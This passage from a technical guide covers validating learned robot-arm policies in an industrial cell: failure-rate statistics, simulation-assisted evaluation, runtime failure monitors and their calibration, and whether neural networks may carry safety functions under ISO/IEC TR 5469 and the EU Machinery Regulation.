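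Even 50 trials give only a rough estimate of a policy's true success rate. If the policy succeeds in 25 of them, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 37 to 63 per cent. With 100 successes in 200 trials, it narrows to about 43 to 57 per cent. In one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, a broadly trained policy succeeded in 33.5 per cent of 200 trials, an interval of about 27 to 40 per cent.

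Ten trials give little information about a policy's success rate. In the lighting experiment, the four policies together succeeded in 20 of 40 trials in normal light and 19 of 40 in dim light. This is a drop of 2.5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from a drop of 23 points to a gain of 19. When the operator accidentally repeated one block of ten trials, the policy again succeeded seven times, but the outcome matched at only six of the ten positions. According to the paper, blocks of ten trials would detect a fall in success rate from 70 to 40 per cent only about 12 per cent of the time.

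### What a run without failures proves

A policy that completes every test pick may still have a considerable failure rate. If it fails with probability *p* on each independent pick, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 picks without a failure, the true rate could still be 1 per cent, or six failures an hour at 600 picks an hour.

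| Picks without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows per year | Test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 36,000 | 30 minutes |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3,600 | 5 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 360 | 50 hours |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 36 | 500 hours |

A single failure in 300 picks raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1 to about 1.6 per cent. For rates this close to zero, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends Wilson or exact Clopper–Pearson intervals over the usual approximation. It also notes that such bounds do not show that a policy copes with changed conditions. For example, a bound calculated from tests on dry parts does not apply to oily ones.

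Repeated picks of the same part are also weak evidence about other parts. If the policy handles all five held-out types perfectly, the upper bound on the share of new types it cannot handle is still 45 per cent, however many times the team picks each one. An integrator who wants to add types to the sheet without testing them would need many more than five held-out types.

After *T* hours without a failure, the bound on the failure rate is 3/*T* per hour. Showing fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, the upper limit of PL d, takes about 3 million failure-free hours. One robot would need about 340 years running day and night, or 500 years at the example cell's 6,000 hours a year. A hundred robots running day and night would need almost three and a half years, and the policy and conditions would have to stay the same throughout.

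### Why safety-rated hardware can avoid this test

Engineers calculated the failure rate of the Siemens emergency stop from the failure rates of its components, without running the stop for 136 million hours. Manufacturers can estimate component failure rates by testing many identical parts or collecting field data.

Redundancy and self-checks then reduce the rate. Suppose each of two channels fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and a self-check finds any fault within eight hours. The function is lost only if the second channel fails before the check finds the first fault. With *λ* as each channel's failure rate and *T* as the time between checks, this happens at a rate of about:

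λ²·T = (10⁻⁵)² × 8 = 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

In practice, one cause such as overheating can disable both channels. If 2 per cent of failures have a shared cause like this, they add 2 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. These make up most of the total, which is still within PL d.

None of these methods works for a learned policy. Its errors are systematic, so a second copy that receives the same image will usually make the same mistake, and a different policy trained on the same recordings may share the same gaps. There is also no simple self-check for a bad grip, as there is for a welded relay contact.

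The example cell's safety functions and guards protect people when the policy is wrong, so the policy does not need 3 million hours of testing. The tests have to support less demanding figures, such as how often someone must enter the cell to clear a jam. To support the risk assessment's lower figure of one jam in 20,000 picks, the team would need 60,000 picks without a jam, which would take 100 hours.

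### What simulation can add

Simulated picks are cheap, but a simulator may get friction or reflections wrong. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct for this by repeating each real trial in simulation and measuring the difference:

estimated success = average of additional simulated trials + average of (real − simulated) in paired trials

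Suppose the example policy succeeds in 96 per cent of 2,000 additional simulated picks. In 100 paired trials, it succeeds 90 times on the real arm and 95 times in simulation. Subtracting this difference of 5 percentage points from 96 per cent gives an estimated real success rate of 91 per cent. In experiments, this approach needed 20 to 25 per cent fewer real trials for a similarly precise result, but it brought no benefit when simulation and reality differed too much.

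The method needs many paired trials to rule out rare failures. Even if simulation and reality agree in all 300 paired trials, they could still disagree in up to 1 per cent of cases. A million simulated picks without a failure would therefore still leave the bound on real failures at about 1 per cent. An integrator also cannot assume that a policy will always succeed less often in reality than in simulation, since two tasks in the Toyota evaluation had higher success rates on the real robot.

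Simulation is more useful for finding failures than for proving there are none. *ROBOGATE* concentrates its simulated tests near the boundary between success and failure. In the example cell, engineers could vary friction, grip position and the arrangement of the bin across thousands of simulated picks, then recreate the worst cases with real parts. If the policy drops an oily bar when holding it by one end, they can add demonstrations of that case or keep oily parts out of the bin.

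## Monitoring whether the policy is still within its training conditions

The condition sheet excludes oily parts, but after release someone can still tip a batch of them into the bin. The first sign may be an odd reflection in the camera images or a part that slips. A runtime monitor is software that checks for such signs while the policy runs and raises an alarm when it finds them.

### Unfamiliar inputs and failing attempts

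A monitor can estimate whether the current input is unlike the training data, or whether the current attempt is about to fail. Either can be true without the other. If the operator wears orange gloves instead of the blue ones in the recordings, the images are unfamiliar, but the policy may still load the part correctly. A dry bar may swing and slip out if the policy grips it slightly too near one end, even though the images look like thousands in the recordings.

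Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, tested monitors on five tasks, including runs with changed conditions such as blocks of a different size. The policies sometimes succeeded despite these changes, and a monitor that reacts only to novelty raises a false alarm in those runs. One earlier method, which measures how far an image is from clusters of familiar ones, flagged 76 per cent of all successful runs. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) describes a two-stage remedy in which a detector marks unusual observations and a vision-language model then discards the harmless ones.

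### How monitors calculate a score

Most monitors calculate a score several times a second and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. Some calculate the score from the input alone, for example with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. An autoencoder trained only on familiar images usually rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly, so the monitor uses the rebuilding error as the score.

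Other methods estimate how probable an observation is. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to turn observations from successful runs into Gaussian noise centered on zero. The network turns a new observation into a vector *z*, and the score is ‖z‖². A high score means the observation is improbable.

Random network distillation uses two networks. Engineers give the network *g* random weights and never train it. They train the network *f* to reproduce *g*'s outputs on familiar observations *o*. The score is the remaining difference:

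score = ‖f(o) − g(o)‖

The outputs of *g* are arbitrary, but *f* can match them only for observations similar to those it was trained on. Römer and colleagues apply this method to the policy's internal encoding of the images, because unusual encodings indicate failure better than unusual raw images do.

Disagreement among models is another sign that an input is unfamiliar. If an engineer trains five networks on the same data from different random starting weights, their outputs tend to match on familiar images and diverge on others. Five networks take about five times as much computing as one, so a lighter method draws several plans from a single policy and measures how much they differ. Variance is a misleading measure of this difference, because a policy that has learned to pass an obstacle on either side produces widely spread plans even when all of them are good. Römer and colleagues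 therefore use entropy, which is low when the plans form a few tight groups and high when they are scattered.

A monitor can also compare each plan with the one before it. Suppose the example policy plans ten targets, or one second of movement, and carries out five before planning again. The last five targets of the old plan and the first five of the new one cover the same half-second. If the old plan leads to the fixture and the new one back to the bin, the pick is probably going wrong. STAC makes this kind of comparison using many sampled plans. Xu and colleagues measured 1.45 seconds per check with 256 samples, much longer than the 0.1 seconds between the example policy's targets. *ActProbe* (2026) describes a lighter monitor that uses only the inconsistency between successive plans and the size of the planned movements.

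A classifier can monitor the policy's activations, the intermediate numbers that the policy calculates between the image and the action. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network to output a failure score from activations recorded during successful and failed runs. This classifier adds less than a millisecond to each step. But each training label applies to a whole run, so the classifier also learns to treat the normal first seconds of a failed run as failure.

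Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, changed the training to avoid this. The new training requires only that the highest score in a failed run exceed the highest in a successful one, and that scores within a failed run be higher after their sharpest rise than before it. The resulting alarms came close to when people judged that the failure had begun.

A progress probe needs no failed runs at all. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes $P^2$*, labelled each moment of a successful run with the fraction of the run still to come, then fitted a linear formula that predicts this fraction from the activations. If *t* is the time since the start and *μ* the average length of a successful run, the score is:

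score = predicted fraction remaining − (1 − t/μ)

In the example cell, *μ* is six seconds, so half the pick should remain after three seconds. If the probe's prediction is 0.8 at that point, the score is 0.3 and the pick is well behind schedule. A pause for the operator would produce the same lag, so the monitor's clock has to stop whenever a safety function stops the arm.

Finally, a vision-language model can check recent images against a description of the task. This can reveal failures that no one has recorded before, but it is slow and usually works only once the failure is visible. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured 550 milliseconds per check for Robometer, a model with four billion parameters that estimates progress from video, compared with 0.026 milliseconds for their probe. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which combines a vision-language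 model with STAC. The combination makes sense because a policy can make consistent plans without making progress on the task.

### Choosing the threshold by conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets the threshold from successful runs alone:

1. Run the policy until it has succeeded *n* times under the conditions it will work in, and note the highest score in each successful run.
2. Sort these scores from lowest to highest.
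3. Choose an acceptable false alarm rate α and take as the threshold the score at rank *k*, rounded up to a whole number.

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to fall into any of the *n* + 1 positions among and around the old ones. It exceeds the threshold only in the top *n* + 1 − *k* positions, so:

P(false alarm) ≤ (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1) ≤ α

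*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses an *n* of 19 and an α of 5 per cent, so the rank is 19 and the threshold is the highest score. With fewer than 19 runs, the rank would exceed *n*, and no threshold could give this bound. A false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent requires at least 999 successful picks, or about 100 minutes in the example cell.

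The bound applies to the average false alarm rate over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. With 19 runs, the actual rate exceeds 10 per cent if all 19 scores lie in the lower 90 per cent of possible scores, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁹, or about one in seven. With 199 runs, the probability that the rate exceeds 10 per cent is below 1 per cent.

Calibration limits false alarms but not missed failures. A monitor that produced random numbers would meet a 5 per cent bound on false alarms while missing about 95 per cent of failures. A similar bound on missed failures would require collecting a representative set of failed runs, which Römer and colleagues consider impractical because robots can fail in so many ways.

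Scores usually vary during a run, so many monitors use a threshold that changes with time. This threshold has to be calibrated over the whole run. If an engineer sets a separate 5 per cent threshold for each of the 60 targets in a pick, a good pick has 60 chances to cause a false alarm. Römer and colleagues compared separate thresholds with thresholds calibrated over the whole run, averaging over target false-alarm rates from 1 to 10 per cent. Separate thresholds detected 91 per cent of failures but flagged 35 per cent of successful runs, while whole-run thresholds detected 72 per cent and flagged 16 per cent. Even 16 per cent is above the target, probably because the tests included changed conditions that were missing from the calibration.

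Combining two monitors also changes the bound on the false alarm rate. The rate can reach 2α if an alarm from either monitor counts. If both must agree, it stays at α or below, but more failures go undetected. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) combined a classifier that scores the current image with a network that predicts the effect of the planned action in *ReAP*. They tested the pair on 150 simulated runs of the OpenVLA policy, half of them failures, with α at 15 per cent. When an alarm from either monitor counted, the pair detected 62 of 75 failures and flagged 21 of 75 successes. When both had to agree, it detected 41 failures and flagged 6 successes.

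### When the calibration no longer applies

The bound holds only while conditions match those during calibration. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) notes that hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in how operators work can break this match, so a monitor in long-term use may need recalibration.

Xu and colleagues measured the effect on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel. They crumpled the towel before the start and put an unfamiliar spatula beside it. Some monitors with thresholds set under normal conditions then flagged almost every successful run. Thresholds set from successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but an integrator can collect those runs only after noticing that conditions have changed. In simulation, thresholds set under normal conditions still worked well after the researchers raised a camera by 10 cm mid-run.

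Engineers can prepare a monitor for some changes. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added runs with clutter, new objects and reworded instructions to the data for training and calibrating a *SAFE* classifier. They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are real. On a real arm, F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.54 for the policy π0 and from 0.75 to 0.81 for a variant, π0-FAST. But labelling every run a failure would have scored 0.73 for π0 and 0.77 for π0-FAST, so the improved monitor scored higher than that only for π0-FAST.

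### How many failures monitors detect, and when

The best failure-detection scores that Xu and colleagues tested in 2025 reached an average balanced accuracy of about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on real robot arms. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged as failures, so random guessing gives 50 per cent.

For an integrator, the timing of the alarm matters as much as its accuracy. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran π0.5 in simulation 600 times, and half the runs failed. The table shows the share of failures each monitor had detected by a given point in the run, with false alarms in 5 per cent of successful runs. SAFE-MLP and SAFE-LSTM are two versions of the *SAFE* classifier.

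| Monitor | By 25% of the run | By 50% | By 75% | By the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE-MLP | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE-LSTM | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Robometer | 1% | 8% | 21% | 33% |
| Robometer with further training | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

No monitor detected more than 37 per cent of failures by the halfway point. The probe did reasonably well given that it has only about 2,000 parameters and was trained without any failed runs.

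On a real arm, the probe's results depended heavily on the task. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often a moment after a failure scored higher than a normal one, where guessing gives 50 per cent. The probe reached 92 per cent for moving an open bag of candy but only 26 per cent for pouring coffee beans. When pouring, a failure can occur despite normal actions and changes only a small part of the image. These figures are uncertain because each task had only 20 runs. Probes trained only on other tasks scored 84 per cent on the pouring task.

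In *OGAM*, Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026) report higher detection rates. Their monitor measures how strongly each object in the image influences the policy's action and compares the pattern over time with that of a successful run. They tested four policies in simulation on reworded instructions and limited each run to 20 seconds.

| Policy | Failures stopped | Successes stopped | Median time of stop |
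|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 58 of 67 | 3 of 63 | 10.3 s |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13 of 15 | 5 of 115 | 9.6 s |
| UniVLA | 24 of 25 | 3 of 105 | 11.5 s |
| π0.5 | 11 of 11 | 5 of 119 | 5.0 s |

The perfect result for π0.5 is based on 11 failures and is compatible with a monitor that misses up to 24 per cent of failures. Only the wording of the instruction varied in these tests, and in most of the missed failures the right object had influenced the action but the gripper failed to grasp it. The example cell uses one fixed instruction, so failed grasps would probably make up most of its failures. The monitor also ignores the first two seconds and triggers only after a deviation has lasted three seconds, so it cannot stop a six-second pick until at least five seconds have passed.

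Liu and colleagues compared the time of each alarm with the start of the failure, which they estimated with a vision-language model. On OpenVLA, the monitor by Römer and colleagues detected about 51 of 75 failures, but its alarms came almost half a run late on average. Liu and colleagues' own monitor detected about 61, with alarms slightly before the failure began. Diff-DAgger, another earlier method, detected almost all of π0's failures early, but it also flagged more than 90% of successful runs.

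An early alarm is useful only if the robot can still recover. So *CheckVLA* (2026) had people mark the last recoverable moment in each failed run without having seen the monitor's output. In the example cell, the last moment to recover from a bad grip is probably just before the arm lifts the part over the edge of the bin, because after that the part can fall on the floor.

Monitors do not transfer reliably to new tasks. Liu and colleagues' monitor reached a balanced accuracy of 68 per cent on three tasks missing from its training data, compared with 77 per cent on familiar tasks. On a real two-armed robot, monitors trained separately for each task reached between 71 and 90 per cent. An integrator who adds a new part type should therefore retest the monitor as well as the policy.

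### Alarm rates in the example cell

Suppose 1 per cent of the example cell's 600 picks an hour fail, and a monitor detects 90 per cent of failures with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. Of the 6 failures an hour, it detects 5.4 and misses 0.6. It also flags 5 per cent of the 594 good picks, which adds 29.7 false alarms. The operator gets about 35 alarms an hour, of which 15 per cent are real.

With *p* as the policy's failure rate, *d* as the share of failures detected and *f* as the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is:

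p·d/(p·d + (1 − p)·f)

The table shows how the result changes. The second row uses the progress probe's detection rate from the simulated tests.

| Picks that fail | Failures detected | False alarm rate | Alarms per hour | Share that are real | Missed failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 35 | 15% | 0.6 |
| 1% | 64% | 5% | 34 | 11% | 2.2 |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 11 | 48% | 0.6 |
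| 0.1% | 90% | 5% | 31 | 2% | 0.06 |

As the policy becomes more reliable, a larger share of the monitor's alarms are false. If only one pick in 1,000 fails, about 98 per cent of alarms are false, and the operator will soon learn to ignore them. The integrator can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the monitor will then detect fewer failures, so the case in the third row requires a better monitor.

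The hourly alarm count is still useful when most alarms are false. At 35 alarms an hour, the count typically varies by about six either way by chance. If someone knocks a camera and the false alarm rate doubles, the count rises to about 65, which is very unlikely to be chance. The integrator can use individual alarms to interrupt picks and the hourly count to detect when the cell no longer matches the policy's training conditions. Because alarms can cluster by bin, the integrator should estimate normal variation from the cell's own records.

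### Responding to an alarm

If a person spent a minute on each of the 35 alarms, the cell would lose more than half its working time. Most alarms therefore need an automatic response that suits the stage of the pick.

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| The gripper has not closed yet | Delete the queued targets, back away on a taught path and retry with new images |
| The gripper is holding a part | Slow down, keep the gripper closed and let a taught program return the part to the bin |
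| A second alarm follows on the same part | Make a normal stop and call a person |
| The hourly count is far above normal | Make a normal stop and check the cameras, lighting and parts |

If each retry takes six seconds, 35 alarms take up three and a half minutes an hour. If false alarms on successive tries were independent, only about 1.5 of the 30 false alarms an hour would lead to a second alarm and a call. The real number will be higher, since a part that looks odd once will probably look odd again.

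Slowing down gives the monitor more time and reduces how far a dropped part travels, but it does not correct a bad grip. It also causes a progress probe to register a delay, so the monitor has to allow for the lower speed. Retrying makes sense only if something changes, such as the approach to the part or the position of the parts in the bin, because otherwise the policy will probably repeat its mistake.

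Like the policy, the monitor must not be able to change safety limits or reset a protective stop. If the monitor flags a pick as doubtful, a normal stop is enough, because the safety functions act separately if a person comes too close.

The safety functions have to work even when the monitor raises no alarm. At 0.6 missed failures an hour, the example monitor misses 3,600 a year. Most will be harmless, such as a missed grasp, but the monitor cannot distinguish these from a failure that hurts someone. These figures do not settle whether a monitor could qualify for a performance level.

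Darwish and colleagues' monitor is also slow. It needs at least five seconds, long enough for an arm moving at 1.0 m/s to travel five metres, whereas the light curtain's stop begins after 0.15 seconds.

Even a perfect task monitor would not protect the operator. Suppose the arm is bringing a familiar part to the fixture on a familiar path when the operator reaches in to brush away a metal chip. The images resemble the demonstrations, which also show gloved hands at the fixture, and the pick is about to succeed. The monitor correctly raises no alarm, and only the separation monitoring stops the arm before it reaches the operator's hand.

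## Deciding whether a learned component may carry a safety function

The separation monitoring at the fixture uses a conventional sensor, a scanner near the floor. At 1.0 m/s, the required distance is 2.08 m with the scanner and 1.48 m with a camera system that tracks the operator's hands. Such camera systems usually contain a neural network trained on images of people, so to shorten the distance by 60 cm, the integrator would have to let a learned component carry a safety function.

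A network could also set the arm's speed limit, or judge whether the scene is safe enough for the arm to move. Robot makers and standards experts disagree about how much of this to allow.

### The dispute

In *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (EHS Today, July 2026), Michael Bearman argues that AI may choose a robot's route but should not decide whether the robot stops for a worker. MarketScale's *Robot Safety Is a Survival Skill, Not a Perk* identifies him as chief administrative and safety officer at Vecna Robotics, which sells warehouse robots. He writes that nobody fully understands how an AI-based safety system will behave in every situation, so it has no true fail-safe. He wants a safety layer with defined, verifiable logic that works even when the navigation model is wrong.

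This is a convincing case against giving the example policy any control over stops. It is weaker against a separate network that only detects people, because that network could keep working when the policy fails. The remaining objection is that nobody can verify the network's logic.

Bearman also gives an example of a hazard that conventional safety functions miss. In 2018 a robot in a New Jersey warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. The robot did what its designers intended, but its safety system did not account for what the robot was carrying. Bearman recommends a risk assessment of each site. A network that analyses the scene might also detect such a hazard, which a speed limit cannot do.

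Amir Sharif, founder and chief operating officer of 3Laws, wants the standards to change. His company sells robot safety software and could profit from the change, and he sits on the advisory board of Robotics 24/7, which published his article. He argues that fixed cages limit robots that keep learning new tasks, and he proposes a virtual cage whose zones grow and shrink as the robot and people move. He would also replace some expensive safety-rated sensors with an array of cheaper, diverse ones and validate the array as a whole.

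The 2025 edition already allows more of this than Sharif suggests, since it covers dynamic limiting and separation monitoring. Sharif does not want the moving zones to rely on AI perception alone, so he adds a "deterministic safety kernel" that behaves predictably even if perception fails. But a kernel that calculates the permitted speed from the distance to the nearest person needs that distance to be correct. If the network overlooks the operator, the kernel will still allow the example arm to move at 1.0 m/s.

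Diverse sensors help only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a camera and a radar each fail to detect the operator on one approach in 1,000. If these misses are independent, both sensors miss one approach in a million. If a tenth of the misses have a cause that affects both sensors, such as an operator crouching behind the bin, both miss about one approach in 10,000.

*AI robots in industrial automation* (Naden, 2026) quotes Riccardo Mariani, who leads the joint ISO and IEC working group on AI and functional safety. He has also led industry safety at Nvidia, which sells computers and software for robots. Mariani wants to combine "inside-out" safety functions in the robot with "outside-in" ones in the building. In the example cell, a ceiling camera could detect a second worker hidden from the scanner by a rack.

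If the ceiling system overlooks a worker, the scanner still protects them as long as the system is only allowed to slow or stop the arm. The error can injure the worker if the system is also allowed to declare the floor clear and raise the speed limit.

### Why a neural network has no performance level

Assigning a performance level to a safety function requires a specification to check the function against and a rate of dangerous failures, and a neural network that detects people usually has neither.

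An engineer can write the requirement for a light curtain in one sentence: switch off the output within 11 ms when an object at least 30 mm thick interrupts the beams. The requirement for the network might be to detect every person, but nobody can define in pixels what every person looks like, including one who is crouching, wearing a welding mask or visible only as a glove behind a steel part. Developers use training images instead of a definition. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, lists the lack of a specification among the problems of verifying AI, along with limited test coverage, unpredictability and drift. Its full text is public in an identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

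Engineers can calculate the rate of random faults in the processor that runs the network, but that rate does not cover errors from the trained weights, which are systematic. The weights do not wear out. If a fixed network fails to detect a crouching operator, it will normally fail every time it receives the same image, until someone retrains it.

High accuracy on single images can be misleading because consecutive images are almost identical, so a network that misses the operator once may well keep missing them. Suppose the network overlooks people in 1 per cent of images and processes ten images a second. If the errors were independent, the chance of missing the operator for a full second, in which the arm can travel a metre, would be 0.01¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰. Correlated errors make this much more likely.

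Measuring the detector's error rate in the cell itself would take the same 3 million failure-free hours as for the policy, or 150 million approaches without a miss if the operator approaches the fixture 50 times an hour. A detector is easier to test than a policy because engineers can run it on recordings from thousands of sites. But the recordings must represent the cell, and developers cannot use recordings they tuned the network on as proof.

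Some robots, such as the humanoid that Ding and colleagues tested at Siemens, cannot stop safely without software of this kind. Established methods could rate the test cell's light curtain and safety PLC, but the robot's own reaction had no known failure rate and therefore no performance level. The paper also mentions a neural monitor from other research that predicts whether a humanoid can still stop safely and intervenes before it is too late. Ding and colleagues consider its output a probabilistic confidence, not a certifiable guarantee.

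### Standards for AI in safety functions

TR 5469 gives guidance and sets no requirements. It notes that mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI and that some forbid it. Its example classification sorts AI by usage level, which is how close the AI is to the safety function, and by how well engineers can verify it. The table applies the usage levels to the example cell.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible use in the example cell |
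|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions in the safety system | A network detects the operator and triggers the stop |
| A2 | Works in the safety system without making its decisions | A network checks whether the scanner's window is dirty |
| B1 and B2 | Helps only during development | An AI tool helps write or test the safety program |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A runtime monitor changes how often the arm reaches a limit |
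| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it | The policy runs on a fully separated computer |

Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra verification. For Class III, the committee knew of no adequate methods in 2024. The software libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, but TR 5469 describes the deep learning model itself as more likely to be Class II or III.

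A Class III model is therefore acceptable only at level D, where existing standards are enough because the AI cannot affect the safety function. Level D is also the only level where the AI may keep learning during operation.

It is debatable whether the example policy qualifies for level D. The report's example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act, and the policy does this whenever it crosses a limit. The integrator can reply that the policy has no access to the safety settings and that the limits protect people no matter how often the policy crosses them.

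That reply is weaker when stops are frequent, because each stop wears the contactors, the switches that cut the power. Ding and colleagues explain that engineers rate contactors by the number of switching cycles. Suppose 10 per cent of a certain type have failed dangerously after 1.3 million cycles. At one stop an hour, or 6,000 a year, the contactors take more than 200 years to reach that point, but at 60 stops an hour they take only 3.6 years. An integrator who wants to claim level D should count the stops and replace the contactors in time.

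A forthcoming successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440 (*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*), has three parts: requirements, guidance and examples. The proposal for the guidance, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, covers both AI within safety functions and conventional safety functions around AI, as in the example cell. ISO/IEC closed the comment period for the draft examples on 11 April 2026, and later that month Naden described the specification as still in development. Mariani's group is also working on TS 25223, which covers calculating the uncertainty of AI systems.

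ISO is developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance. Sharif reported in January 2026 that it was still a working draft.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), directly addresses learned safety functions and applies from 20 January 2027. It treats software as a safety component if a company sells it separately to fulfil a safety function.

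Its strictest assessment procedures cover safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems built in. Third-party assessment is compulsory for these, according to the European Parliament's summary. If the system is built into a machine, the procedure applies only to that system. The example policy is not in this category because it fulfils no safety function.

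The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), which sells testing and certification, says the term is broader than many technologists might assume. It could be read to cover only networks that keep learning in operation, or to include networks with fixed weights as well, because their behaviour came from training.

Even under the narrow reading, a network that detects people may need third-party assessment, because devices that detect people are on a second list. Makers of those devices can do without a third party only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, from the French occupational safety body EUROGIP, reported in August 2026 that no harmonised standards on AI were yet available under the Regulation.

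Under the Regulation, the manufacturer must also set the safety limits in the risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change them in a way that could be hazardous, even while the machine is learning. A network could lower the example arm's speed limit from 1.0 to 0.5 m/s when the cell looks crowded, but not raise it to 1.2 m/s when the cell looks empty.

If a self-evolving machine has software-based safety functions, it must record data on their decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. For a scanner, times and distances might be enough. For a neural network, the record would probably have to include images, because nobody could tell from the output alone why the network overlooked someone.

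The manufacturer's risk assessment has to cover any change in the machine's behaviour that the manufacturer intends and can foresee. According to a recital in the European Union's original text, this includes planned software updates. Whether an unplanned retraining is a substantial modification is a separate question.

### "Defined task and movement space"

The control system of a self-evolving machine must not make it act beyond its "defined task and movement space". If this requirement applies to the example cell, workspace limits can enforce the movement space but not the task.

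Suppose a learned policy controls an arm that loads steel parts from a bin into a fixture, and a worker leaves a spanner in the bin. The arm grips the spanner, carries it to the fixture at 0.8 m/s and presses it into place. The safety controller does not react to this mistake, since the arm stays within its workspace limits throughout.

Other devices can enforce some of the task's requirements. A scale in the gripper could reject a 0.5 kg spanner when every listed part weighs 3 kg. It would not detect that the policy had loaded a part upside down, so the fixture also needs a shape that accepts the part in only one orientation.

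The integrator could define the task more broadly, for example as moving any object from the bin to the fixture. The policy would then exceed its task less often, but the risk assessment would have to cover every object that might end up in the bin. A narrow definition is better if the cell has devices to check that the robot stays within it.

When the state of the art cannot fully meet one of the Regulation's requirements, the manufacturer has to come as close to the objective as possible. This gives an integrator some leeway for errors that no available device can detect, but it does not excuse leaving out a scale that would have detected the spanner.

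### The link to the AI Act

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) took effect on 27 July 2026. It moves most of the AI Act's technical requirements for AI that performs safety functions in machines into the Machinery Regulation. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would otherwise have added these as a second set of requirements.

The Commission now has to write the additional AI requirements in delegated acts that must apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation may therefore apply without them for about 18 months after January 2027. EUROGIP points out that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Until standards on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use the AI Act's harmonised standards to show compliance.

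A recital in the Omnibus also clarifies that AI fulfils a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI that serves only automation or performance does not qualify, even inside a regulated machine. Under this test, the example policy has no safety function, but a network that detects the operator does. A runtime monitor may or may not have one, depending on whether its maker sells it to prevent injuries or to reduce jams.

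The EU law test differs from the one in TR 5469, which is based on the AI's effect on the safety system. A policy that wears out the contactors can therefore be at level C in TR 5469 without fulfilling a safety function under EU law.

### What a certificate covers

A maker may advertise a product as certified and AI-based even if the certificate does not cover the network's output. In the robot arm tests by Parma and colleagues, for example, the safety radar's rating did not cover the camera's estimate of body positions. An integrator should check what the testing body assessed.

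| Subject of the certificate | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Processor and self-tests | Random hardware faults are rare or detected | Whether the network recognises people |
| Software that runs the network | The computer carries out the network's calculations correctly | Whether the trained weights are any good |
| Development process | The maker followed set procedures | How often this version overlooks someone |
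| Complete detection function | The device detects people under stated conditions at a stated PL | What happens under other conditions |

The integrator could use the network for separation monitoring only if the complete detection function were certified. Certification would require solving the problems of specification and failure rate, and the conditions stated in the certificate would have to match those in the cell. A network certified for detecting standing adults in a warehouse aisle would not be suitable for detecting gloved hands among steel parts.

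The Siemens cell shows how to draw this boundary. Ding and colleagues left the humanoid's lidar-based obstacle stop out of the safety case because nobody had established its performance level, fault detection or independence. They also claimed no performance level for the program on the robot that receives the stop signal, because it runs on a computer without a safety rating, even though it follows an industrial programming standard.

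### A decision for the example cell

The integrator should keep the scanner and the 2.08 m distance for separation monitoring unless a suitable certified detector is available. A learned camera system can still be useful alongside the scanner. If it detects the operator turning towards the fixture, the control program can slow the arm early or send it back to the bin, which avoids a protective stop.

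The integrator can check that the network is only an addition by repeating the risk assessment as if the network were switched off. If every risk is still acceptable, the network can fail without removing protection that the cell needs. The cell fails this check if, for example, the integrator has moved the operator's workstation 60 cm closer to the robot because the camera tracks hands. In that case, the network is carrying a safety function without a performance level.

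## Validating the cell and repeating the checks after retraining

The example cell's design is complete, but most of its figures are still calculations. Before handing the cell over, the integrator has to show that the real arm stops, slows down and stays inside its zone as the design assumes. Some of these results hold for any policy, but others are no longer valid once someone loads a new one.

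### What Part 2 requires before hand-over

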